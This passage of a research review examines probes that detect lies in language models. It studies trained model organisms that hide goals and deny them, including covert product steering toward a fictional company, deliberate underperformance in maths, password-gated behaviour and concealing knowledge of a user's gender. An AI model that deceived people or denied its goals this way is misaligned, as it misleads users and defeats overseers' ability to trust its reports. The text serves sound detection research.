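- P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent), when the model knows the answer and has an instruction or incentive to mislead.

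The second formula counts every wrong answer the model gives when it intends to lie, including answers to questions it would have got wrong anyway. Huan and colleagues reduce this problem in one experiment by using questions that the model rarely gets wrong when it tries to answer correctly.

Huan and colleagues compared the activations of three sets of replies from Llama 3.1 8B: correct answers, hallucinations (wrong answers given when the model was supposed to be correct), and lies. The sets formed different clusters when projected onto two dimensions, and hallucinations were generally closer to correct answers than lies were. They take this as a sign that the model represents lies and hallucinations differently.

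But correct answers and hallucinations both came from prompts that asked for the truth, while the lies came from prompts such as "Tell me that Paris is the capital of Germany". The plot shows hallucinations close to correct answers and lies further away, which is also what it would show if it mainly reflected the instruction. Huan and colleagues report no error rate for the separation and say they didn't benchmark their lying signal as a detector. They also count every wrong answer given in good faith as a hallucination, so the plot can't show whether lies differ more from made-up answers or from learned misconceptions.

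Another of their experiments gives some evidence that lying involves a separate process. They switched off the 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads (units that move information between tokens) whose removal most reduced lying. When the model was then told to lie, its rate of wrong answers fell to about its normal hallucination rate. This suggests that a model can lose the ability to lie on request without becoming better informed. But the heads may only have been passing on the instruction, in which case the model stopped lying because it no longer registered the request.

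### Known and unknown answers in one model

Comparisons within a single model avoid the problem of different weights. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) makes such a comparison using multiple-choice questions. The method borrows from a police technique in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and look for signs of recognition.

Dingeto reads the activation at the end of each answer option and finds the average difference between right and wrong options on questions the model knows. Each option on a new question then gets a recognition score r, the dot product of its activation with this direction. The measure of conflict is the gap between the best-recognized option and the one the model chose:

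D = max r − r(chosen)

If the four options score 5, 2, 1 and 1 and the model chooses the first, D is 0. If it chooses the second, D is 3. If it recognizes none and they all score about 1, D is close to 0 whatever it chooses. D comes much closer to measuring conflict directly than residual rank does, because the option scores identify *which* answer the model recognizes.

The test used three versions of Gemma 2 9B that give wrong answers to questions they can answer under other conditions, such as when the prompt contains a password. A question counted as known if the original model got it right in every rotation of the answer order. D separated wrong answers to known questions from answers to unknown ones with AUROCs of 0.72, 0.85 and 0.89. I find these scores more believable because they are well short of *Rift*'s perfect ones.

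The known and unknown questions were different, so some of the separation could come from their subject or difficulty. A detector that read only the text had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.66, which suggests that these differences explain part of the result but not most of it. As a further check, Dingeto tested models after unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove knowledge. The models' recognition of the right answers fell to about the level for questions they had never known.

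D measures whether the model recognizes a better answer than the one it gives, which can happen without a lie. The Llama model that answered "Arctic fox" after six correct answers of "polar bear" might also have a high D, although Simhi and colleagues gave it no reason to lie. To separate lies from failures of recall, the test would need a third group, made up of known questions that the same model gets wrong while trying to answer correctly. Dingeto counts every wrong answer to a known question as concealment, including any failures of recall.

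## Identical sentences that are lies in one case and honest in another

"I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model writing it knows the answer, and an honest report if it doesn't. The sentence is the same in both cases, so a detector that gives the lies higher scores must be using something besides the words of the reply.

Using identical sentences stops a detector from relying on the wording of the reply, but lies and honest denials still follow different questions, because a single model can't both know and not know the answer to the same question. The questions it can answer may be easier or about better-known subjects, and the activations for a reply also carry information about the question before it. A detector could respond to these differences instead of the lie.

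### How much the wording gives away

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on the knowledge-denial set in Liars' Bench, where a user who means harm asks a model whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the set's 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies.

A detector that flags every denial, without looking at any activations, would catch 89.9% of the lies and pass 93.3% of the honest replies. When a detector gives only two possible scores, and ties count as half, its AUROC is the average of these two shares:

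AUROC = ½ (0.899 + 0.933) = 0.916

This problem also occurs with statements other than denials. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten features of a model's visible answer matched or beat probes on its activations when the model wrote its answers freely.

One detector that Al Zami and colleagues built reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on the Llama set by recognizing denials, whether honest or not. It flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest replies in which the model claimed to know the answer.

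They therefore also scored each detector on an "identical-text slice", which contains only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, this leaves 78 lies and 112 honest replies.

### Directions from role-play

Al Zami and colleagues used role-play to build the detector that flagged denials. They had each model answer the same 30 questions in various roles and averaged its activations for each role. They then subtracted the average for the honest roles from the average for the deceptive ones, which gave them a direction without needing any labelled lies.

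An earlier version of this method used eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. Al Zami and colleagues added four roles that deny knowledge they have, including an "amnesiac witness", and six honest counterparts. The direction from all 25 roles detected Llama's lies well in general, with an average AUROC of 0.899 over five datasets, compared with 0.778 for a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions at the same layer.

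Its AUROC fell to 0.721 on the identical-text slice. The direction from the earlier roles scored 0.715, and the one from the ten new roles 0.712.

These scores are well above 0.5, but random directions can score as high. If the lies and the honest replies differ strongly in any way, such as the subject of the question, many directions will overlap with that difference by chance. Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies, and the middle 95% of the scores extended up to 0.733. On the full set of denials and other replies, that range extended up to 0.926. A score inside the range may reflect a real difference between the two groups, but it is not evidence that the direction detects lying itself.

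### The knowledge direction

Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction from what the model knows instead of how it behaves in a role:

1. They had Claude Opus write 60 general questions that a 70-billion-parameter model can certainly answer, and 60 that nobody can answer because they concern private, unrecorded details of real places.
2. They put each question into the benchmark's own template, which asks the model only whether it knows the answer.
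3. They wrote the reply for the model. Every question got the same two denials in turn, one being "I do not know the answer." and the other a slightly longer version. This gives 240 replies.
4. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply, at the model's middle layer.
5. They subtracted the average for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones, and scaled the result to length 1.

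The direction v is proportional to h̄(known) − h̄(unknowable), where h̄ is the average activation for each kind of question. The denial is false when the question is answerable, so a higher score counts as a sign of lying.

Answerable and unanswerable questions need the same replies so that the effect of wording cancels out when we subtract their average activations. Suppose each activation has a knowledge number, which is 1 for an answerable question and 0 otherwise, and a wording number, which is 5 for one denial and 3 for the other. The answerable questions give (1, 5) and (1, 3), which average to (1, 4). The unanswerable ones give (0, 5) and (0, 3), which average to (0, 4). The difference is (1, 0), which contains only the difference in knowledge.

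Other differences between the two sets of questions do not cancel out. A text classifier could tell the sets apart 95% of the time, so the direction may partly measure their subject or form. Al Zami and colleagues repeated the procedure with more closely matched pairs of questions, which the classifier separated 86% of the time. The new direction was almost the same as the old one (a cosine of 0.99, where 1 means identical). This makes it less likely that the direction depends on particular topics, but Claude wrote both the original and the new questions, and both versions contrast ordinary questions with ones about unrecorded details.

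The table gives the AUROCs on replies with the same wording. The honesty probe was trained on honest and dishonest instructions, and the last column gives the upper end of the range for random directions.

| Model | Lies / honest replies | Role-play directions | Honesty probe | Knowledge direction | Random directions, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 / 112 | 0.712–0.721 | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
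| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 494 / 729 | 0.647–0.784 | 0.766 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 435 / 128 | 0.504–0.550 | 0.543 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34 / 85 | 0.484–0.624 | 0.481 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction beat the random directions clearly on Llama and Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but did not beat them on Gemma. The Gemma test is the weakest because it has only 34 lies and its replies share only their opening sentence. On a slightly larger set of Gemma's denials, the direction tended to score honest replies above lies, with an AUROC of 0.378.

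The honesty probe also did better than the random directions on Llama and Mistral, and on Llama there was no clear difference between it and the knowledge direction. So a direction learned from instructions can separate some lies from honest replies with the same words. But at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe flagged none of Llama's 139 lies.

### Unknowable and merely unknown

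When nobody can answer a question, the model may detect that the detail is unrecorded without trying to retrieve it. The benchmark's honest denials instead respond to technical questions that have answers, but that this model can't answer.

Every question in the benchmark has an answer, so if the direction only measured whether a question has an answer, it would give the lies and the honest denials about the same score. On Llama and Mistral it must measure something more, which could be whether the model knows the answer or how difficult or specialized the question is. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) uses made-up entities for a similar purpose. No model can have learned about them, but the unknown cases may again be recognizable in other ways.

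Al Zami and colleagues also tested the Gender Secret models, which know the user's gender and deny it. The detector has to separate false denials about gender from true denials about other things. They rebuilt the knowledge direction inside the specially trained Llama model, and its AUROC was 0.861, compared with up to 0.824 for random directions. When they ran the same conversations through the original Llama, which had not learned the secret, the AUROC was 0.629, so the text alone doesn't explain the whole result. On the Mistral Gender Secret model, the AUROC was 0.440, so the Llama result may not generalize.

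### What counts as a knowing falsehood in FIBS

In the other main design, a model denies having a hidden goal. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a simple case in which a model was trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question. When another model interrogated it, it convincingly denied this unless the interrogator gave a password. A monitor that reads only the denial may have no evidence that it is false.

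*Telling FIBS* calls a response a knowing falsehood if it asserts something the model believes to be false. The researchers count a model as believing a statement if at least one of these conditions holds:

- **Evidence in the conversation.** The conversation clearly supports the statement, for instance through the output of a tool.
- **Neutral questioning.** The model reliably gives the statement when the researchers remove the pressure to say otherwise and change as little else as possible.
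- **Training.** The model predicts its training text well, and could do so only by treating the statement as true.

The model's private reasoning counts as part of the context, not the response. A model that reasons "I know the user is male" and then denies knowing it has knowingly said something false, even though the truth appears in its reasoning. The researchers removed this reasoning before their main tests so that the probes couldn't rely on it.

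The probes learned almost entirely from falsehoods that are evident from the conversation. The hidden-goal tests therefore check whether the probes also work when recognizing a falsehood depends on information that only the model has.

### The same denial from two models

In one test, two specially trained models denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials.

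Because both models deny the same goal, the subject of the question can't explain this result. But the two models have different weights, and Zolfaghari's results suggest that probes can tell almost any two separately trained models apart. This is less of a concern here because the *Telling FIBS* probe learned to detect falsehoods, not to identify models. Still, one model's training could raise all of its probe scores for a reason unrelated to lying.

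A model called bird-labs avoids this problem because a single line of its prompt switches the goal on and off. If the line says the user is an enterprise customer, the model steers its answers about GPUs (the chips used to run AI models) towards a fictional company, Bird Labs. If it says the user is on the free tier, the model behaves normally. On new questions, the model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and none of 159 answers to free users. It told both groups that it didn't have the goal.

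With the enterprise line, the probe separated the model's denials of this goal from its honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. At a threshold that flags 2% of the honest denials, it caught 94% of the lies. With the free line, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials about Bird Labs. The word "enterprise" alone can't trigger the probe, because the honest denials of other goals had the same enterprise line and mostly scored low.

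This is the strongest evidence in the study that a probe can track something about the model's state and not just the question or the weights. But with the free line, denials about Bird Labs still tended to score higher than denials of other goals (an AUROC of 0.745), so the question may contribute to the score. The denials also differ in wording, noticeably so in two published examples. A strict test would give the model the same scripted denial in both conditions, as Al Zami and colleagues did when they built their knowledge direction.

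### Denials of present and absent goals

The other seven models come from Cooney and colleagues and always have their goals, so their honest denials are about the other models' goals. For example, the model that invents citations is lying if it denies making up references, but not if it denies promoting Bird Labs.

The question has to be specific for this to work, because any model with a secret would be lying if it answered "no" to "Do you have any undisclosed triggers?" The researchers screened 700 questions and removed 153 that were too general or covered more than one of the goals.

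Across these seven models and bird-labs, the probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 and caught a median of 40% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. A simpler method, asking each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91 and 39% of the lies caught. On the two models that hide what they assume about the user's gender, the simpler method did much better than the probe, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.96 against 0.81 and 0.83. Even when a model denies a lie in writing, its next-word probabilities may still contain evidence of the lie.

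The probe performed worst on the model that underperforms in maths (AUROC 0.63), which may not always believe that it has the goal it denies. At the 2% threshold, the probe caught only 13 of that model's 282 lies. The model's reasoning tends to contain phrases like "I am trained to underperform", while the gender models reason that they know the user's gender. The activation oracle also performed worst on the maths model's lies.

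The probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of underperformance, but it may have been responding to the wrong answer in that example rather than to the lie. In these conversations, the model gives a deliberately wrong answer to a maths question before each lie, but answers a question on some other subject, such as GPUs, before each honest denial. A fairer comparison would put the same wrong maths answer before both kinds of denial.

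### "Yes" after a pressured exam answer

In the exam test, the researchers gave each question an answer key that either matched the model's consistent choice or pointed to another option. They could then compare a lie with an honest reply to the same question from the same model.

One test question is how the Middle Palaeolithic differs from the Upper Palaeolithic. Without an answer key, the largest Qwen3.5 model always chose option C, that stone tool traditions became more varied. When it was given a supposed key that listed D, the model argued for D, and its visible answer didn't mention the key. The researchers then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and supplied the reply "Yes." That reply is true if the key listed C and false if it listed D.

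On most of the larger models, the most flexible probe caught between 53% and 97% of the false replies while flagging at most 7% of the true ones. On the two smallest models, it also flagged many honest replies. Comparing the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" often worked just as well, as it did with the hidden goals.

The same "Yes" follows different text in the two cases. In one, the model has just defended the option it believes, and in the other, it has defended an option it would normally reject. If its usual choice is correct, a probe could separate the two cases by detecting the wrong answer instead of the lie about the key. To rule this out, researchers could use questions that the model consistently gets wrong, with a key that points to the right answer. The answer it gives under pressure would then be correct, but the "Yes" would still be false.

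### Comparing the designs

Each comparison holds some things fixed and lets others vary:

| Comparison | Same question? | Same weights? | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical "I do not know the answer" replies | no | yes | The subject or difficulty of the question |
| Two models denying the same goal | yes | no | Other effects of their training |
| One model denying its own goal and other goals | no | yes | Whether the question touches on what it was trained to do |
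| The bird-labs model with enterprise and free users | yes | yes | The user's tier and small differences in wording |
| "Yes" after an exam answer | yes | yes | The answer that the model has just defended |

Al Zami and colleagues control best for wording, but the hidden-goal tests control better for the question. The naive-liar comparison in *Rift*, like the test with two models, is weaker because it compares separately trained models.

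Another way to control for the text is to use every question and every reply in both conditions. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* does this with a puzzle in which an ant moves around a grid and a sentence gives its final position. The researchers reshuffled the true positions among the puzzles, so each sentence was true for one path and false for another. A control given only the sentence scored exactly 0.5. This tests whether a model can recognize a falsehood, not whether it lies, but researchers could use the same idea for lies. They would need two models, one for each condition, that each know a fact the other doesn't. They could create these by training the models on different made-up facts, and averaging over many such pairs would reduce the effect of differences in their weights.

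### Is knowing the answer the same as lying about it?

A model's knowledge and its reply can combine in four ways:

| | Writes "I don't know" | Writes "I know" |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | Lie | Honest |
| Doesn't know the answer | Honest | Lie, if it is aware that it doesn't know |

Every reply in the identical-text slice is in the left column. A perfect knowledge detector and a perfect lie detector would give the same results on these replies, so the slice can't show whether the knowledge direction detects knowledge or lying.

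The full set can distinguish a lie detector from a knowledge detector. Of Llama's 2,000 honest replies, 1,865 are not denials. Suppose the model knows the answer in all of these, and every lie is a false denial. A perfect knowledge detector would score the lies and these 1,865 replies the same, and would rank the lies above only the 135 honest denials. Its AUROC as a lie detector would be 0.5 × 0.9325 + 0.0675, or about 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

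The knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.865 on the full set. When Al Zami and colleagues removed the part of the direction that responds to the wording of a denial, the AUROC fell to 0.349, which means that honest replies tended to score higher than lies. We would expect this more from a measure of knowledge than from a measure of lying.

Dingeto's method for recognizing the right answer to a multiple-choice question has the same property. In one experiment, it identified the right option 89% of the time when the model was hiding its knowledge and 88% of the time in the honest control. The score reveals a lie only when compared with what the model wrote.

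A simple way to make that comparison is to add a denial score to the knowledge score. If each is 0 or 1, a false denial scores 2, while an honest denial and an honest claim to know the answer both score 1. The main detector in *The Geometry of Lies* works roughly like this, since it adds the knowledge direction to a role-play direction that responds strongly to denials.

Suppose a detector adds *a* to a reply's score if the model knows the answer and *b* if the model denies knowing it. A false denial scores *a* + *b*, while a false claim to know scores 0. An honest claim to know scores *a*, and an honest denial scores *b*. With positive weights, the false claim therefore scores lower than either honest reply. No other weights fix the problem, because the two lies and the two honest replies have the same total, so the lies can't both score above the honest replies. A detector has to check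 whether the model's knowledge and its reply conflict, which a sum of the two can't do.

This may be why the method did badly on a model that makes up citations. On that model's replies in the *Aletheia's Quest* competition, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.239, and the combined detector had 0.408. When a model fabricates a source, it usually claims knowledge it lacks. A knowledge direction should give any invented answer a low score, whether the model made it up deliberately or in good faith. It could therefore avoid mistaking hallucinations for lies, but it would then also miss lies that consist of made-up facts.

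A model that falsely says "I do not know the answer" may be making an honest mistake, because it could be able to answer a question without realizing it. In a small experiment, Al Zami and colleagues subtracted the knowledge direction from Llama's activations as it replied to the benchmark's questions without pressure to lie. The share of replies denying knowledge rose from 5% to 70%, although the model still gave the right answers when the researchers checked. Random directions of the same size raised the share by at most 10 percentage points. If the change made the model misjudge its own knowledge, its denials were honest mistakes, but a benchmark that checks only whether it can answer would label them lies.

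## Beliefs of a persona the model is playing

If someone tells a model "You are a staunch flat-earther" and then asks whether the Earth is a globe, the model answers that the Earth is flat. Without that instruction, it would say the Earth is round. The flat-Earth answer is false, but whether it is a lie depends on whether we judge it against the beliefs of the ordinary assistant or those of the flat-earther.

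### Whose belief counts?

Von Klinski and colleagues count the answer as a lie because it contradicts what the assistant believes by default. They accept that such answers aren't clear examples of deception, but argue that users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for writing it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, make a similar point about actions. If a chatbot tricks someone into sending real money to a bank account, that person loses the money even if the chatbot was only playing a role.

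The other answer is that the flat-earther is sincere. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as role-play "all the way down". On their view the helpful assistant is a character too, so the flat-earther's words don't contradict a true voice behind it. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation, with "quasi-beliefs" of its own. If so, the flat-earther in one conversation could have different beliefs from the assistant in another. Cooney and colleagues also accept that a role-play prompt may make a model sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case its answer isn't a lie by their definition.

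Part of the disagreement is about whether the model has beliefs or goals of its own, apart from the character's. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, compare several theories of role-play in language models. At one extreme, the model is like a human actor who could drop the role and act on goals of its own. At the other, only the characters have beliefs, and the model just produces the characters. Even the first theory doesn't make the flat-earther a liar, because, as Smith and colleagues point out, actors who knowingly say false things expect the audience to know that the words are fiction.

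Even if beliefs belong only to characters, a character can still lie, make a mistake or make something up. Shanahan and colleagues suggest telling these apart by asking the same question many times. A character that is making things up will give varied answers, while a mistaken one will keep giving the same answer. A lying character may also be consistent, but what it says should depend on what the listener knows. In their example, a dishonest car dealer has one customer who knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another who knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer misleads each about the fact they don't know, so comparing the two conversations exposes the lie. By this test, a character that tells everyone the Earth is flat is making an honest mistake.

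A lie detector can judge a statement against the model's default beliefs or against those of the persona it is playing. A detector that uses the default beliefs should flag "the Earth is flat" whatever the persona, so it will also go off during role-play that a user has asked for. A detector that uses the persona's beliefs should pass that sentence from a flat-earther and flag "the Earth is round" instead. But it would give no warning if a model drifted into a harmful persona and gave bad advice that matched that persona's beliefs.

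### True and false replies under one persona

To see which belief existing probes follow, von Klinski and colleagues wrote prompts for 15 personas that reject established facts. Five are present-day, such as an astrologer, five are fictional, such as a Harry Potter wizard, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. The prompts describe the persona but don't tell the model how to answer. Each persona has about 100 yes-or-no questions. The wizard, for example, is asked whether a winged horse is a living animal.

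Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice, once as the ordinary assistant and once as the persona. The researchers kept the 1,486 questions on which all three models answered correctly as the assistant and clearly said the opposite as the persona. This gives 8,916 replies, two per question from each model.

They checked the assistant's default belief with five samples per question and discarded the questions it got wrong, so every false reply in the dataset also contradicts that belief.

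In this dataset, a probe could succeed just by recognizing the prompt, because every false reply follows a persona prompt and every true reply follows the assistant's. The researchers therefore ran a second test with both replies placed after the persona prompt, so that the flat-earther says in one example that the Earth is flat and in another that it is round.

Comparing the two tests helps show which property a probe detects. The table gives the AUROC we would expect from a perfect detector of each property. A high AUROC means the detector rates true replies as more honest than false ones.

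| What the probe follows | Each reply under its own prompt | Both replies under the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's default belief | 1 | 1 |
| The active persona's belief | 0.5 | 0 |
| Whether the prompt sets up a persona | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whether the reply fits the prompt | 0.5 | 0 |

A probe that follows the persona's belief can't separate the assistant from the flat-earther when each has its own prompt, because both say what they believe. Under the shared prompt, the true reply is the insincere one, so the probe ranks every pair backwards, scoring the false reply as more sincere.

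Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. These are the AUROCs for Llama, averaged over the 15 personas:

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, Zou and colleagues' method | 0.92 | 0.82 |
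| Similar instructions, Apollo Research's method | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Role-play scenarios with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Truthful and deceptive DolusChat replies | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 |

Most of the probes do well in the first column, but several do much worse in the second. The "Did you lie?" probe, from Cooney and colleagues, usually ranks the true reply as the less honest one. We would expect this if the probe responds partly to the prompt and partly to the persona's belief. The follow-up question is addressed to the flat-earther, who may well have lied if he has just said that the Earth is round. Someone who judges honesty by the persona's belief could count this result as a success.

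When the researchers put both replies after the assistant's prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99, so the drop doesn't happen simply because the true reply came from a different prompt.

The DolusChat probe, which was trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt, was the most consistent of the earlier probes. Under the shared prompt, it also reached AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96 on the two Gemma models. Other probes that had worked on Llama failed on Gemma. Zou and colleagues' honesty direction fell from 0.98 to 0.20 on Gemma 3, and the truth probe trained on chat replies fell from 0.67 to 0.22 on Gemma 4.

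### Three properties that can pass for honesty

In the shared-prompt test, the true reply also contradicts the persona's belief, doesn't fit the prompt, and is less likely to be what the model would write. Von Klinski and colleagues built three more tests to separate these properties. In each, a probe that tracks the competing property instead of truth will rank the replies backwards.

Models usually assign higher probability to true answers than to false ones. In this test, the model sees a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer. The prompt includes 16 completed rounds, most of them answered wrongly, and then asks whether 11 is a prime number. At this point the model assigns higher probability to "No" than to "Yes". The wrong answer was the more likely one in every example.

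The prompt tells the model to play Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. Unlike the flat-earther prompt, it doesn't push the model to voice the false belief. The probe has to rank a reply of 42 above a reply of 13.

In an example about following instructions, the prompt contains the question 7 + 6 and requires the answer to be a single number in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" follows the rule but gives the wrong sum.

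The results for Llama were:

| What the probe learned from | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions, Zou and colleagues' method | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Instructions, Apollo Research's method | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
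| "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| DolusChat replies | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

Every earlier probe fails at least one test. Apollo Research's instruction-based probe ranks likely falsehoods above unlikely truths. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe's scores for Nora are exactly reversed. It is the only probe to score above 0.5 on the bracket test, probably because its scores tend to be reversed in general.

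The bracket test shows that these probes can mistake disobedience for dishonesty, but that confusion doesn't fully explain why they fail on personas. The DolusChat probe scored lowest of all on this test but highest among the earlier probes under the shared persona prompt. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.17 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounders they haven't found. The Nora test may also put too little pressure on the model. Her prompt leaves the model free to disagree with her, whereas a "staunch" flat-earther has little room to say that the Earth is round.

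### A probe trained on disobedient answers

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own logistic regression probe on three kinds of example. The first two are plain and negated statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the symbols of chemical elements. In the third, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers supply both possible replies and label "Yes" honest and "No" dishonest.

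This third kind of example stops the probe from using obedience or likelihood as a shortcut. The obedient wrong answer received over 99% of the two replies' combined probability. The probe reads the activation at the end-of-reply marker, which is the same token for every reply.

On Llama, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.98 with both the separate prompts and the shared persona prompt, and 1.00 on all three confounder tests. On the Gemma models, it scored between 0.90 and 0.99 on the personas. The researchers say the confounder results are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove those shortcuts. The persona results are better evidence, since the training data contained no personas.

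Two changes account for most of the improvement over the original truth probe. Reading the end marker instead of the last token of the statement raised the score on Llama's personas from 0.63 to 0.90. Adding the disobedient answers raised that score to 0.98 and the score on the bracket test from 0.11 to 1.00.

Fictional personas were the hardest for the probe. Under the shared prompt, its score for the Harry Potter wizard was 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that training text describes fictional worlds so extensively that models entangle facts about them with facts about the real world.

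### What the new probe shows about honest mistakes

The new probe recovers what the assistant believes even when the model is playing someone who disagrees, but the experiment doesn't show how the probe classifies honest mistakes. The researchers labeled the training answers by whether they were factually correct, and removed the questions that the assistant got wrong. In the remaining data, an answer is therefore false exactly when it contradicts the assistant's default belief. This is the identification problem again, because a perfect detector of falsehood would score just as well.

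The probe can't read a fact that the model never learned, so it should leave most sincere misconceptions unflagged, though it may flag those that conflict with other facts the model has learned.

The discarded questions would make a good test if the assistant gives the same wrong answer all five times. A belief probe should rate that answer as honest, while a falsehood probe should flag it if the model has any information that the answer is wrong. Researchers could also write a persona who is right where the assistant is wrong. The default-belief definition would count that persona's true answer as a lie. Invented answers need a separate test, because this dataset only has questions that the models can answer.

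Even if the probe does not flag honest mistakes, it was not trained to detect whether the model is asserting a sentence as true, so it would probably flag fiction as well as the flat-earther's claims.

### Do models accept what they say in a role?

If playing a role changed what the model treats as true, the flat-earther's answer would look more like an honest mistake. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. They compared false statements that the persona would have believed with false statements that the persona would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light waves travel through a "luminiferous aether". If the role changes what the model treats as true, a truth probe should score the two kinds of statement differently once the model takes on the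 role.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that playing a persona shifted a truth probe's scores slightly towards the persona's beliefs. With every method of creating a persona, the probe gave higher scores to falsehoods the persona would have believed than to those it would have rejected. With a prompt alone, this happened for all 15 personas. But the falsehoods the persona would have believed still didn't score as true. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised their average score by only 0.05, to 0.43, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Statements that were true both in the persona's time and today scored 0.86.

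The models didn't defend these beliefs much either. The researchers had the model state a belief in character, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The trained Llama stood by the era's false beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements. It often backed down while staying in character, so dropping the role doesn't fully explain the low figure.

More thorough training had a bigger effect. One method trains the model to prefer replies that fit a short description of a character's voice and worldview, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. Llama models trained this way defended the era's false beliefs 62% of the time, and the probe scores for those beliefs rose by about 0.12. The models also denied modern facts much more often than the original model.

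The largest change came from training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, which makes a model behave badly in general ("emergent misalignment"). In Llama, this raised the probe's scores by 0.28 for false claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse those responsible. Across all the topics tested, the model defended false claims 56% of the time. A model trained this way may be closer to holding false beliefs than to playing a part.

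So a prompted persona seems mostly to say things that the model still represents as false, which supports using the default belief as the standard here. Persuasive prompts, by contrast, flipped Slocum and colleagues' truth probe, perhaps because they argued for a claim, while a persona prompt only assigns a role. The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Sturgeon and colleagues note that their probe may be tracking coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They also put the statements in the user's message, which, as von Klinski and colleagues point out, leaves it unclear whether the model would make them itself.

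### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

A role that develops over several messages may have a stronger effect than one set up by a single prompt. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They trained a logistic regression on yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with both possible answers supplied. They then measured how well the resulting direction separated right from wrong answers at different points in a conversation:

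margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

Here φ is the classifier's score, and the sum runs over all questions q. If the right answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, the question subtracts 3. A negative total means the direction now gives wrong answers higher scores than right ones, on average.

Lampinen and colleagues first found a direction that reversed when the user told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it some reversed answers. The direction may have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled according to the real facts. Von Klinski and colleagues later used much the same idea in their probe.

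The improved direction still reversed during longer conversations. In one, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the direction rated wrong answers to questions about chakras as more factual than right ones, though it still worked on general science questions. The model's own accuracy changed in a similar way, falling from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. An auditor who checked the direction only on general facts during the conversation would therefore see no sign that it had stopped working on questions about chakras.

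The reversal probably reflects the role more than a lasting change of belief. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth as the model took each side. A science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun had very little effect. Replaying a script written by another model had similar effects to having the model write the conversation itself. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as the model reorganizing its representations to fit whatever part it is playing.

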